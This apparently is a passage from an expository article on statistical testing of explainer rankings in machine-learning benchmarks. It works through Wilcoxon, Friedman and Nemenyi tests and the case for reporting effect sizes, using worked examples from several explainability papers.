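# Statistical Testing of Explainer Rankings: One-Sided Wilcoxon Tests and Claims of a Best Method from Few Seeds

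## How explainers are scored and how the Wilcoxon signed-rank test works

Machine-learning models such as neural networks usually return a prediction without giving a reason for it. An explainer is a method that tries to explain a single prediction by assigning an importance to each part of the input, such as each pixel of an image, word of a sentence or atom of a molecule. Researchers have proposed dozens of explainers, which often disagree about which parts mattered for the same prediction. Benchmarks compare explainers by running them on the same problems and scoring the results.

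Many of these tables show in bold the highest score and every score that is not significantly lower according to a one-sided Wilcoxon test. The purpose of this bolding rule is to avoid declaring a winner when the lead could be due to chance. Some statisticians would rather rank the explainers across many datasets and first test whether they differ at all. Others would report the size and uncertainty of each difference instead of giving a verdict. Much of the disagreement concerns very small samples, often five repeated runs or fewer.

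### Explainers, tasks and seeds

Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, trained graph neural networks, which take a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds, to predict whether the molecule contains a boron atom. This is one task: a single prediction problem with its own data. It is a deliberately easy one, and its advantage is that the correct explanation of a positive answer is obvious. The boron atom matters and no other atom does. A correct answer of this kind, fixed in advance by the people who built the benchmark, is a ground-truth explanation. (It is only correct if the model really does rely on the boron, which Proszewska and colleagues checked by swapping the boron for carbon and watching the model's predictions fail.)

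The score for this task is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. With only one correct atom, the boron, the AUROC is the share of the other atoms that the explainer rates as less important. Suppose a molecule has 35 atoms, about the average in this dataset, and the explainer rates the boron above 30 of the other 34. The AUROC is then 30/34, or 0.88. A perfect explainer scores 1, and random importances score 0.5 on average. The explainer's overall score for the task is its mean AUROC over all test molecules that contain boron.

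That number would change if the researchers ran everything again, because training a neural network involves random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of the training examples. Some explainers also draw random samples. A seed is the number that fixes these choices for one run. "Five seeds" means five runs, normally with five separately trained models, so each explainer gets five scores.

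Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, separates fixed factors, whose specific values the experimenter wants to compare, from random factors, whose values are drawn by chance from a large set and over which the experimenter wants to generalise. In a comparison of explainers, the explainer is the fixed factor and the seed is a random one. The statistical problem is to judge whether the gap between two explainers is large compared with the variation across seeds.

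### Why the scores come in pairs

Some trained models are easier to explain than others. If explainers A and B are applied to the same five models, both tend to score lower on the harder ones. Their scores are therefore paired by model, and it makes sense to study the paired difference, which is A's score minus B's on the same model.

A small equation shows what pairing buys. Williams uses it for the losses of two predictors on shared test cases, and it carries over directly to explainers on shared models. Write the score of explainer i on model j as

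score(i, j) = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where μ is the overall mean, αᵢ the contribution of the explainer, βⱼ the contribution of the model (how easy it is to explain) and εᵢⱼ whatever noise remains. Subtract B's score from A's on the same model and the βⱼ cancels, because it appears in both. What remains is α for A minus α for B, plus the difference of two noise terms. If the noise has variance σ² and the models vary in easiness with variance τ², then a difference between scores from two unrelated models has variance 2σ² + 2τ², while a difference within one model has variance 2σ² only. When τ² is large, pairing removes most of the variation that would otherwise hide a real gap. Drug trials rarely have this luxury, as Williams points out, since a patient can usually receive only one of the two treatments. Benchmarks have it almost for free.

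The pairing depends on both explainers being applied to the same model, which a shared seed number does not guarantee. Some networks have an explanation mechanism built into their architecture. If B is such a mechanism and A explains an ordinary network, then the two scores for seed 3 come from different models and may have only the seed number in common.

### The vocabulary of a significance test

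A significance test starts with a null hypothesis, here that neither explainer has an advantage, meaning that on any model a difference of a given size is as likely to favour A as B. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Readers often mistake it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

The analyst chooses a significance level, usually 0.05, before looking at the scores, then rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below that level. When the null hypothesis is true, a test at the 0.05 level rejects it at most 5% of the time.

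Which results count as "extreme" depends on whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. A one-sided test counts only results that favour an explainer named in advance, such as those in which A beats B by at least as much as observed. A two-sided test also counts equally lopsided results in favour of B. The null distribution of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test is symmetric, so when A is ahead, the two-sided p-value is twice the one-sided p-value, up to a maximum of 1. The one-sided test therefore makes rejection easier, but the analyst must commit to a direction before seeing which explainer won.

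Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when a difference of a stated size exists. It grows with the number of observations and the size of the difference. A low-powered test usually returns a large p-value whether or not the explainers differ, so "not significantly worse" in a benchmark table is very weak evidence that an explainer is as good as the one it was compared with if the test had low power.

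### The signed-rank procedure

Frank Wilcoxon published the test in 1945. For n paired differences it runs as follows.

1. Subtract B's score from A's on each model.
2. Set the signs aside and rank the differences by absolute size, with rank 1 for the smallest and rank n for the largest.
3. Add the ranks of the positive differences to get W+, and the ranks of the negative differences to get W−. The two sums always add up to n(n+1)/2, so either one determines the other.
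4. Find the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a W− as small as the observed one or smaller. This is the one-sided p-value for the alternative that A scores higher.

Take two explainers and five seeds, with both explainers applied to the same model at each seed.

| Seed | A | B | A − B | Rank by size | Signed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.80 | +0.04 | 4 | +4 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.79 | +0.03 | 3 | +3 |
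| 3 | 0.85 | 0.80 | +0.05 | 5 | +5 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.79 | +0.02 | 2 | +2 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.81 | −0.01 | 1 | −1 |

A wins on four of the five seeds and loses narrowly on the fifth. W+ is 4 + 3 + 5 + 2 = 14 and W− is 1, which sum to 15, as expected for n = 5.

For step 4, no table of the normal distribution is necessary. Keep the five absolute sizes as they are and consider only the signs. Under the null hypothesis each sign is a fair coin flip, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible patterns of signs, all equally likely. Each pattern yields some value of W−, and counting the patterns gives the exact null distribution. Its lower end looks like this:

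| W− | Ranks with a negative sign | Patterns | Probability of this W− or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | 1/32 = 0.031 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/32 = 0.0625 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3/32 = 0.094 |
| 3 | 3, or 1 and 2 | 2 | 5/32 = 0.156 |
| 4 | 4, or 1 and 3 | 2 | 7/32 = 0.219 |
| 5 | 5, or 1 and 4, or 2 and 3 | 3 | 10/32 = 0.313 |

Only two of the 32 possible sign patterns give a W− of 1 or less: the one in which A wins every pair, and the observed one, in which A loses only the pair with the smallest difference. The one-sided p-value is therefore 2/32 = 0.0625, and the two-sided value is 0.125. At the usual level of 0.05 the analyst cannot reject the null hypothesis, so if A has the top score in a table, B is also set in bold. If A had won every pair, the one-sided p-value would have been 1/32, the lowest possible with five pairs.

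Counting patterns by hand becomes tedious for larger n, but a short recursion can count them. Let u(n, w) be the number of ways to choose ranks from 1 to n that add up to w. Each choice either leaves out rank n or includes it, in which case the remaining ranks add up to w − n. Hence u(n, w) = u(n − 1, w) + u(n − 1, w − n), starting from u(0, 0) = 1. Dividing u(n, w) by 2ⁿ gives the exact probability of a rank sum of w.

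For large samples analysts often use a normal approximation instead. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, gives the formula, with W for the smaller of the two sums:

z = (W − n(n+1)/4) / √(n(n+1)(2n+1)/24)

Demšar intends the normal approximation for more than about 25 observations. For smaller samples, most textbooks print exact critical values. In the example with five seeds, z is (1 − 7.5)/3.71 = −1.75, which corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.040. The approximation therefore rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level, although the exact calculation on the same data does not. If a paper reports only "Wilcoxon test, p < 0.05" for five runs, readers can't tell which calculation it used.

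### Ties and zeros

Scores rounded to two or three decimals often produce differences of equal size, or of exactly zero, and the procedure above does not cover either case. Differences of equal size are usually given the average of their ranks, so two differences tied for ranks 3 and 4 both get 3.5. For zeros, Wilcoxon later recommended dropping them and reducing n. John Pratt proposed in 1959 to keep the zeros while assigning ranks but leave them out of both sums. He had shown that when zeros are dropped, lowering all of A's scores slightly can make A look significantly better.

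Demšar follows another convention and splits the ranks of the zeros evenly between the two sums. His worked example compares two versions of the decision-tree learner C4.5 on 14 datasets, with and without tuning the minimum number of examples per leaf. Two datasets show no difference, so they share ranks 1 and 2 and contribute 1.5 to each sum. Two more differ by 0.005 in opposite directions and get rank 3.5 each. The rank sums are 93 for the tuned version and 12 for the untuned one. For n = 14 and a two-sided test at 0.05, the smaller sum is significant if it is 21 or less, so Demšar rejects the null hypothesis. Dropping the two zeros would have left 12 differences and a smaller sum of 6.5, and the conclusion would have been the same because there are 14 datasets and the result is lopsided. The convention matters more with five seeds, where dropping a single zero leaves four pairs and only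 16 sign patterns.

### What the test assumes and what it is about

Treating the 2ⁿ sign patterns as equally likely requires two assumptions. The differences must be independent, so that the sign for one model carries no information about the sign for another. Under the null hypothesis, each difference must also have a distribution symmetric around zero, so that +0.03 is as likely as −0.03. Symmetry follows if the two explainers are interchangeable, meaning that swapping the labels A and B within a row would leave the probabilities unchanged. The differences need not be normally distributed.

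Two explainers can have equal mean scores without the differences between their scores being symmetric about zero. If A loses to B by 0.01 on nine models in ten and beats it by 0.09 on the tenth, the mean difference is zero. With enough models, the signed-rank test will still reject the null hypothesis in favour of B, because most of the rank sum comes from the models where B wins.

The test responds to the centre of the distribution of differences rather than to the two means, and its alternative hypothesis is that this whole distribution has shifted. For n = 5, the individual differences and the averages of every pair of differences make 15 values. When there are no ties or zeros, W+ is exactly the number of these values that are positive. In the example, 14 of the 15 are positive, and the only negative one is the difference for seed 5, −0.01. The median of the 15 values, a common estimate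 of the centre, is 0.03, slightly larger than the 0.026 difference between the mean scores of A and B.

The centre and the mean can also favour different explainers. Suppose A had scored 0.61 on seed 5, 0.20 below B. Its mean would fall to 0.786, below B's 0.798, but W+ would still be 10 against a W− of 5, and the estimated centre would remain at +0.03 in favour of A. Benchmark tables usually show means, while the tests use ranks, so the printed numbers and the bold type can refer to different properties of the same scores.

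### The paired t-test on the same five differences

The older and more common alternative is the paired t-test, which divides the mean difference by its estimated standard error. For the five seeds the mean difference is 0.026 and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.0230, so

t = 0.026 / (0.0230/√5) = 2.53

With four degrees of freedom the one-sided p-value is about 0.03. By the t-test A is significantly better than B at the 0.05 level, and by the exact signed-rank test it is not. (Two-sided, neither test rejects: the p-values are 0.065 and 0.125.)

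The t-test gives a smaller p-value because it uses the actual sizes of the differences and assumes they come from a normal distribution, so its p-values aren't limited to multiples of 1/32. If the differences are normal, the t-test has more power. It needs this assumption when there are fewer than about 30 observations, but Demšar objects that nobody can tell whether it holds, because tests for normality have little power on samples that small.

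He also objects that outliers distort the t-test. Suppose that in the example A scored a perfect 1.00 on seed 3 instead of 0.85, so that its lead there grew from 0.05 to 0.20. This should not weaken the case for A, but the standard deviation of the differences grows faster than their mean, so t drops to 1.52 and the one-sided p-value rises from 0.03 to 0.10. The signed-rank result stays the same because 0.20 has rank 5, just as 0.05 did.

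Demšar recommends the signed-rank test for comparing two methods over several datasets, mainly because it is safer when the t-test's assumptions fail. This seems like the right default for benchmark scores, which cannot exceed 1 and often include a few bad runs. The two p-values in the example, 0.03 and 0.0625, are rather similar evidence of an effect, and the tests give opposite verdicts mostly because the 0.05 threshold happens to fall between them.

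### The other Wilcoxon test

Wilcoxon's 1945 paper also contained the rank-sum test, often called the Mann-Whitney test. It compares two unpaired groups of scores, for instance when A and B explained different sets of models. The analyst pools all the scores, ranks them from lowest to highest, and adds up the ranks in each group, without computing differences between scores. The null distribution comes from all the ways of dividing the pooled scores into two groups of the given sizes. For two groups of five, there are 252 ways.

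Both tests are called the "Wilcoxon test", and papers do not always state which one they used. B-XAIC, for example, refers in its table captions to a "one-sided Wilcoxon test", which could be either.

Choosing between the signed-rank and rank-sum tests can change the result in either direction. Suppose B scores 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 on five models of very different difficulty, and A scores one or two hundredths higher on each. The signed-rank test gives a p-value of 1/32, or about 0.031, the minimum for five pairs. The rank-sum test gives about 0.35. It loses power because it ignores the pairing, so the βⱼ term doesn't cancel and the two groups overlap almost completely.

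In the example with five seeds, however, the rank-sum test gives the smaller p-value. Pooling the ten scores and giving tied scores their average rank produces a rank sum of 37.5 for A and 17.5 for B. Of the 252 ways to divide the scores into two groups of five, only 7 are at least as favourable to A, so the one-sided p-value is 7/252, or 0.028, well under the signed-rank test's 0.0625. A and B do not rise and fall together across these five models, so pairing removed no noise, and the rank-sum test has a finer set of possible p-values. But the 252 divisions are equally likely only if any score could have ended up in any position, including A's score on seed 1 changing places with B's on seed 4. When the two explainers shared their models, the design justifies only swaps within a row, so the smaller p-value is not a reason to prefer the rank-sum test.

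### Checking the method on a published table

The exact calculation is simple enough that readers can use it to check other people's results. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa, 2025) compared explainers for models that classify time series such as heartbeat recordings. Two of the explainers were Anchor, which produces if-then rules directly, and LIME, which produces numerical importances that the PHAR system then converts into rules. The score combined how many cases a rule covers with how reliably the model's prediction agrees with it. Scores were paired by dataset, not by seed. Both explainers had results on ten datasets, with a median score of 16.89 for Anchor and 4.95 for LIME.

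The published result is N = 10, W = 2, p = 0.006. Ten differences have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sign patterns. Three of them give a rank sum of 2 or less: no negative ranks, only rank 1 negative, or only rank 2 negative. The one-sided p-value would be 3/1,024 = 0.003, and doubling it gives 0.0059, which rounds to the published 0.006. The test was therefore two-sided and exact. Barring ties, ranks can add up to 2 only if rank 2 is the only one in the sum, so LIME beat Anchor on exactly one dataset, by the second-smallest margin of the ten.

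Other rows show the same result. In the comparison of Anchor with SHAP, another explainer based on numerical importances, W = 4 and p = 0.014. Seven of the 1,024 sign patterns give a sum of 4 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 2 × 7/1,024 = 0.0137.

Mozolewski and colleagues report N = 10, W = 17 and p = 0.89 for Anchor against LIME on the share of cases in which an explainer produces any rule at all. Another comparison in the same paper has the same N and W but p = 0.32, which is the exact value for ten differences. The p-values probably differ because Anchor and LIME tied on some datasets, giving differences of zero. Explainers often produce a rule for every case, so two of them can easily tie at 100%. If the software dropped two zero differences and used the normal approximation for the remaining eight, the p-value would be 0.89, as printed. The row for Anchor against SHAP on the same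 measure (W = 10, p = 0.92) fits if four zeros were dropped and six differences remained. The N in the table would then be the number of datasets compared, while the number of differences tested would be eight in the first row and six in the second.

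## The case for ranking explainers across datasets with an omnibus test first

The signed-rank test compares two methods, but most explainer benchmarks include about ten. For that case, Demšar recommends ranking all the methods on every dataset, running a single test of whether they differ at all (an omnibus test), and comparing pairs of methods only if that test rejects the null hypothesis.

### Why datasets make up the sample

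A paper that introduces an explainer usually claims that the method is better than its rivals on tasks outside the benchmark too, not just at explaining boron detection. Demšar therefore treats the datasets as the sample. Each dataset contributes one score per method, and repeated runs only make that score more reliable, so a benchmark with seven datasets has a sample size of seven regardless of the number of seeds.

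In *GRAPHNETZ*, a benchmark of graph neural networks, da Costa and Modenesi (2026) trained every network with ten seeds for each task. The GCN architecture was 1.7 percentage points more accurate than the Graph Transformer on Cora, a network of citations between scientific papers, but 1.7 points less accurate on CiteSeer, another citation network. Both differences were significant by a corrected signed-rank test over the ten seeds, and both are probably real. Together they give no reason to prefer either architecture on a new dataset.

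Researchers often combine such results by counting the datasets on which a method wins significantly. Readers do something similar when they count how often an explainer appears in bold. Demšar objects with a thought experiment in which A beats B on each of 1,000 datasets, but never significantly. Any single win could be luck, but 1,000 wins out of 1,000 could not, yet the count of significant wins is zero.

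He also distrusts averages over datasets. An AUROC of 0.80 may be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one, and one total failure can outweigh decent results everywhere else. Ranks avoid both problems but ignore the size of the gaps, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.3.

An omnibus test comes first because there are many pairs of explainers to compare. Nine explainers form 36 pairs. If none of the explainers differ, testing every pair at the 0.05 level produces up to 1.8 false rejections on average. Demšar surveyed papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning from 1999 to 2003 and found many that ran multiple pairwise t-tests, but only a few that corrected for the number of tests.

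### The Friedman test

Milton Friedman published the usual omnibus test for ranks in 1937. It ranks the methods within blocks, which are units on which every method is scored. In Demšar's account, each dataset is a block. With k methods and N blocks, the analyst gives rank 1 to the best method in each block and rank k to the worst, and gives tied methods the average of the ranks they share. The mean of method j's ranks over the N blocks is Rⱼ.

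Under the null hypothesis every ordering of the methods within a block is equally likely, so each mean rank should lie near the middle of the scale, (k+1)/2. The Friedman statistic adds up the squared distances from the middle and rescales them:

χ²F = 12N / (k(k+1)) × Σⱼ (Rⱼ − (k+1)/2)²

For more than about ten blocks and five methods, it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Smaller designs have exact tables. Iman and Davenport showed in 1980 that the chi-squared version rejects too rarely, and Demšar prefers their correction,

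F = (N − 1)χ²F / (N(k − 1) − χ²F)

which the analyst compares with an F distribution with k − 1 and (k − 1)(N − 1) degrees of freedom.

There is another way to write the statistic that makes its meaning clearer. Let r̄ be the average Spearman correlation (the correlation between two sets of ranks) over all pairs of blocks. Without ties,

χ²F = (k − 1)(1 + (N − 1)r̄)

So the Friedman test measures how far the blocks agree on the order of the methods. If an explainer is best on half the tasks and worst on the other half, its mean rank is in the middle, and the test may find no significant difference even though every difference within a task is large. This happened with the graph neural networks, where da Costa and Modenesi report χ²F = 2.04 (p = 0.56) for four architectures over ten tasks. Solving for r̄ gives about −0.04, so an architecture's rank on one task did not help predict its rank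 on another.

In his worked example, Demšar extends his comparison of decision-tree learners to four versions of C4.5 on the same 14 datasets. Their mean ranks are 3.14 (untuned), 2.00 (leaf size tuned), 2.89 (confidence parameter tuned) and 1.96 (both tuned). The Friedman statistic is 9.28, and the corrected statistic is 3.69, above the critical value of 2.85, so at least one version differs from another.

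### The Nemenyi test and the critical-difference diagram

To find out which methods differ, Demšar uses the Nemenyi test. It declares two methods different if their mean ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

CD = q × √(k(k+1)/(6N))

The square root is the standard error of a difference between two mean ranks under the null hypothesis. Within one block, each rank has variance (k² − 1)/12, and the ranks of two methods have covariance −(k + 1)/12 because the ranks in a block have a fixed sum. The difference between two ranks therefore has variance k(k+1)/6, and averaging over N blocks divides this by N. The multiplier q comes from the distribution of the gap between the largest and smallest of k means. At the 0.05 level, it rises from 1.960 for two methods to 3.102 for nine, which keeps the chance of any false rejection near 5% when no methods differ.

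For the four versions of C4.5, the critical difference is 1.25. The best and worst mean ranks are only 1.18 apart, so the Nemenyi test finds no pair that differs, even though the Friedman test rejected the null hypothesis. In this case, Demšar advises concluding only that some of the methods differ. This outcome occurred in only a few of every thousand of his experiments.

A critical-difference diagram shows these results by marking each method's mean rank on an axis, with the best on the right in Demšar's version. A bar above the axis shows the length of CD. Thick horizontal lines join groups of methods that the test does not find significantly different, so two methods differ significantly if no single line covers both.

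The lines can overlap. At the 0.10 level, CD for the C4.5 example falls to 1.12, and the untuned version becomes significantly worse than the two best. The version with the tuned confidence parameter is not significantly different from either the untuned version or the two best, so one line joins it to the former and another to the latter. Demšar calls it nonsense to conclude that this version belongs to both groups, because the data are insufficient to place it. The same caution applies to a bolded set, meaning the top-scoring explainer and all those not significantly worse, since an explainer in it may also be indistinguishable from several outside it.

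### Nine explainers on seven tasks

The critical difference is easy to compute before running a benchmark, and it can be discouraging. With nine explainers and seven tasks,

CD = 3.102 × √(9 × 10/(6 × 7)) = 3.102 × 1.464 = 4.54

Mean ranks can only range from 1 to 9, so CD covers more than half of that span. An explainer with a mean rank of 2 is significantly better only than explainers with a mean rank of 6.54 or worse.

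If the nine explainers ranked in the same order on all seven tasks, the strongest agreement possible, their mean ranks would be 1 through 9. The winner would differ significantly from the explainers in places 6 to 9, but not from those in places 2 to 5, even though it beat them on every task. The test would find a significant difference in 10 of the 36 pairs.

Adding tasks reduces CD slowly because CD is proportional to 1/√N. It takes 17 tasks to bring CD down to 3 ranks and 37 to bring it down to 2. Researchers who only want to compare a new explainer with eight existing ones can get a somewhat smaller CD, because they need eight comparisons instead of 36. With the Bonferroni-Dunn test, which Demšar recommends for this case, q falls to 2.724 and CD to 3.99. They must choose which explainer to compare with the others before they see the scores.

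### Eleven explainers on eight image classifiers

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, followed Demšar's protocol closely. They applied 13 explainers to eight pretrained image classifiers ("backbones"), using the same 1,000 images throughout. One backbone was a convolutional network and the other seven were vision transformers of various kinds. The backbones were the blocks, so the claim under test was about image classifiers in general, not datasets.

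A Friedman test needs a score for every explainer in every block. Two of the explainers use a transformer's internal attention weights and ran on only one backbone, which left 11 for the test. Nishankar and colleagues ran the test once for each of five metrics and multiplied the p-values by five.

| Metric | p | Corrected p | Best mean rank | Significantly worse than the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
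| Localization | 0.00015 | 0.0007 | SmoothGrad, 2.94 | Saliency, Input×Gradient |
| Robustness | 0.00006 | 0.0003 | RISE, 2.50 | GradientSHAP, LIME |
| Sparseness | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | LIME, 1.12 | Saliency, SmoothGrad, Occlusion, RISE |
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.011 | 0.055 | none | none |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.57 | 1.00 | none | none |

The critical difference is 5.34 on a scale of 11 ranks. Across the three metrics with a significant omnibus test, eight of the 30 comparisons with the best explainer are significant. Nishankar and colleagues state that a design with eight backbones can separate the top explainer only from the lowest-ranked ones, and they claim no significance for smaller gaps.

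The localization metric checks whether the most important pixel falls inside a box around the object. Ranking the published scores gives the same mean rank for SmoothGrad, 2.94, followed by Grad-CAM at 4.06, VarGrad at 4.31, LIME at 4.50 and Occlusion at 4.63. SmoothGrad averages the gradient of the model's output over noisy copies of the image, while Grad-CAM weights the last feature maps of the network. Counting wins would favor Grad-CAM, which has the highest or joint-highest score on five of the eight backbones, against two for SmoothGrad. But Grad-CAM comes tenth and eleventh on the two backbones that use a form of attention that needs less compute. The mean scores are 0.875 for Grad-CAM and 0.874 for SmoothGrad, and the Nemenyi test finds their mean ranks far from significantly different.

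The value of the surviving differences depends on the metrics. The box around the object is so large that a random pixel lands in it about 60% of the time, and Nishankar and colleagues prefer a stricter measure, the share of total importance that falls on the object's exact outline and interior. They computed it for six of the explainers. SmoothGrad ranks fourth, with a mean rank of 3.69, and its lead of 1.5 ranks over Saliency is less than the CD of 2.67 for six explainers. The localization result in the table therefore does not carry over to the stricter measure. They also do not treat sparseness as a sign of quality, because LIME assigns importance to large patches, which makes its maps look concentrated for reasons unrelated to the model. That leaves the robustness result, in which explanations from RISE change less under small changes to the image than those from GradientSHAP and LIME.

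Faithfulness correlation is the metric that fails the omnibus test. It alters random sets of pixels and correlates their importance with the change in the model's output. The means lie between −0.072 and 0.085, while scores for single images have a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25, and Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the metric is noise in its standard configuration. The Friedman result implies an r̄ of about −0.02, so the backbones do not agree at all on which explainers are more faithful. But with 1,000 images per mean, the standard error would be below 0.01, so some of the differences on individual backbones may well be real, even though they do not repeat across backbones.

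Nishankar and colleagues treat the result for faithfulness estimate (corrected p = 0.055) as inconclusive for lack of power, but the result for faithfulness correlation (p = 0.57) as a genuine null. This distinction seems too sharp, because with only eight blocks a modest, consistent difference could also produce a p-value of 0.57.

### Thirteen explainers on document models

A larger study may still not produce a clear ranking. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tested 13 explainers on four models that process scanned documents such as forms, receipts and letters, using eight datasets and 17 metrics. For each metric, they ranked the explainers within every combination of dataset and model, then ran a Friedman test at the 0.05 level. If the test rejected the null hypothesis, they compared every pair of explainers with signed-rank tests and applied Holm's correction,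 which sets the strictest threshold for the smallest p-value and a progressively looser one for each larger p-value.

Thirteen explainers form 78 pairs, and on many metrics most pairs did not differ significantly. On non-sensitivity (whether features given no importance have no effect) and sparseness, the vast majority of explainers did not differ significantly, even though their mean ranks were far apart. On completeness, which measures whether the importances add up to the model's output, KernelSHAP ranked ahead of Integrated Gradients, but the difference was not significant.

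For two metrics, monotonicity and infidelity, all or nearly all the explainers fell into one group. Saifullah and colleagues found that monotonicity, which can only be 0 or 1, was usually 0 because even slight noise broke the pattern it tests for. Infidelity was almost the same for nearly every explainer. They dropped both metrics as unsuitable for this setting. This was a good use of a null result, because the wide group came from flaws in the metrics and was little evidence about the explainers.

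They advise practitioners to be cautious about ranking one explainer above another and to test on several datasets and models first. However, they name Occlusion, which covers parts of the input and records how the output changes, as the most faithful and interpretable explainer overall. They base this conclusion on mean ranks averaged over groups of metrics and on inspection of sample explanations, so the pairwise tests only partly support it.

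### How the other explainers affect a comparison

The Nemenyi test compares methods by their mean ranks, which depend on every method in the comparison, so the result for A and B can change when someone adds or removes C. Statisticians had noted this weakness since the 1960s, but most textbooks ignored it. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015; journal version 2016) brought it to the attention of machine-learning researchers.

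In a constructed example, based on a situation that Benavoli and colleagues describe, a research group compares its new explainer, A, with an existing one, B, on 20 tasks. Each wins on ten, with gaps of the same sizes, so both have a mean rank of 1.5 and no reasonable test would find a difference. The group then adds three weaker variants of its own explainer, A1, A2 and A3. B beats all three on the tasks where it beats A and loses to all three on the rest.

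| Explainer | Rank on 10 tasks | Rank on the other 10 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| A1 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| A2 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| A3 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 3.0 |

CD for five explainers and 20 tasks is 2.728 × √(5 × 6/(6 × 20)) = 1.36. A and B are now 1.5 ranks apart, so A is significantly better by the Nemenyi test, even though neither explainer's scores changed. The variants pushed B down three extra places whenever it lost, but they never pushed A down by a similar amount.

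In the image-classifier benchmark, whether SmoothGrad differs significantly from Saliency depends on which other explainers are ranked with them. SmoothGrad has a higher localization score than Saliency on all eight backbones. With all 11 explainers in the pool, the two methods' mean ranks are 6.06 apart, more than the CD of 5.34, so the difference is significant. If the same localization scores are ranked again for only the six explainers that Nishankar and colleagues also scored with the stricter measure, the gap shrinks to 2.44, below the CD of 2.67. The difference is then no longer significant, even though correcting for 15 pairs instead of 55 should make significance easier to reach.

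The verdicts are hard to defend even within the full pool. SmoothGrad also beats Integrated Gradients on all eight backbones, yet that difference is not significant. The verdicts on Saliency and Integrated Gradients differ only because of how many other explainers happen to score between each of them and SmoothGrad.

Benavoli and colleagues found the same instability among seven classifiers on 54 datasets. They compared two of them, naive Bayes and a refinement called hidden naive Bayes, within every pool of four that included both. The difference was significant in seven of the ten pools.

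Extra methods can also hide a difference. In a simulation with 20 datasets, B was better than A by one and a half standard deviations, and the pool also included three much stronger methods. A sign test, which counts wins, detected the difference between A and B 94% of the time, while the mean-rank test detected it less than 5% of the time. B had to beat A on all 20 datasets for the mean-rank test to reach significance. The strong methods always took the top three places, so A and B could never be more than one rank apart, but the test's standard error was √5 times as large for five methods as for two.

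Another problem is that the Nemenyi test computes its standard error as if all orderings were equally likely, but analysts run it only after the Friedman test has rejected that assumption. If one method differs from the rest and the others are all equal, the Nemenyi test no longer guarantees a 5% error rate among the equal ones.

### Pairwise signed-rank tests as the alternative

None of this applies to the Friedman test itself, and Benavoli and colleagues propose to replace only the step that follows it. They use a signed-rank test on each pair of methods and correct for the number of pairs. The result for A and B then depends only on their scores. For naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes, the signed-rank p-value is 0.0002 in every pool, well below the corrected threshold of 0.0042 for four methods. DocXEval follows this approach.

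da Costa and Modenesi cite the same advice but apply it differently. They run signed-rank tests on the seeds within each task and keep the Nemenyi test for comparisons across tasks, which is where the objection applies. In their case it probably makes no difference, since the Friedman test found nothing and the largest gap in mean ranks was 0.80 against a CD of 1.48.

The alternative has a serious drawback in small benchmarks. With seven tasks, the lowest two-sided p-value the signed-rank test can return is 2/128, or 0.016. Nine explainers form 36 pairs, so the strictest threshold is 0.05/36, or 0.0014. No pair can meet it, even if one explainer beats another by a huge margin on all seven tasks. A pair would need at least 11 tasks to meet it. The image-classifier benchmark would have lost all eight of its surviving differences, because the lowest possible p-value with eight backbones is 0.0078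 and the strictest threshold for 55 pairs is 0.0009. DocXEval has up to 32 combinations of dataset and model, which is enough for a pair to be significant, although combinations that share a dataset are not fully independent.

The signed-rank test also brings back some of the problem that ranking within blocks solved. It orders the differences by size across datasets, so it assumes that a gap of 0.10 on one dataset means more than a gap of 0.05 on another. Saifullah and colleagues ranked explainers within each setting because the scales of their metrics vary between settings. The sign test doesn't need this assumption, but it has little power. With ten tasks, one explainer must score better on nine of them to reach significance, even before any correction for the number of pairs.

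For a benchmark of the usual size, the options are a pairwise test whose results depend on which other explainers are in the pool and a signed-rank test that may be unable to reject anything. The signed-rank test seems the better default once there are a dozen or more tasks. With fewer, the data can support little more than the Friedman test and the mean ranks, and readers should put little weight on any pairs reported as significantly different.

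Demšar later moved away from significance tests. The tutorial *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2017), which he co-wrote, argues that machine-learning researchers should abandon null-hypothesis tests and compare classifiers with Bayesian methods.

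## The case for reporting the size of a difference and its uncertainty

People who consult a benchmark table usually want to know how far explainer B trails explainer A and whether the gap is small enough to ignore. Bolding B means only that a test failed to find a difference between them. The statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland made this objection in the title of a 1995 note for medical researchers, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Critics of the bolding rule would report the estimated difference between two explainers with a range of plausible values, and call them equally good only if the data rule out a gap large enough to matter.

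### Why "not significant" does not mean "equally good"

*Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016), the tutorial that Demšar co-wrote, compared five classifiers on 54 datasets. The signed-rank test found no significant difference between two refinements of naive Bayes (p = 0.65), or between plain naive Bayes and a decision tree (p = 0.46). A bolding rule would therefore bold the weaker member of either pair along with the stronger one. But the tutorial's estimated probability that the accuracies are practically the same, meaning within one percentage point, was 0.96 for the first pair and 0.004 for the second. Naive Bayes and the tree probably each win clearly on some datasets, so neither comes out ahead overall.

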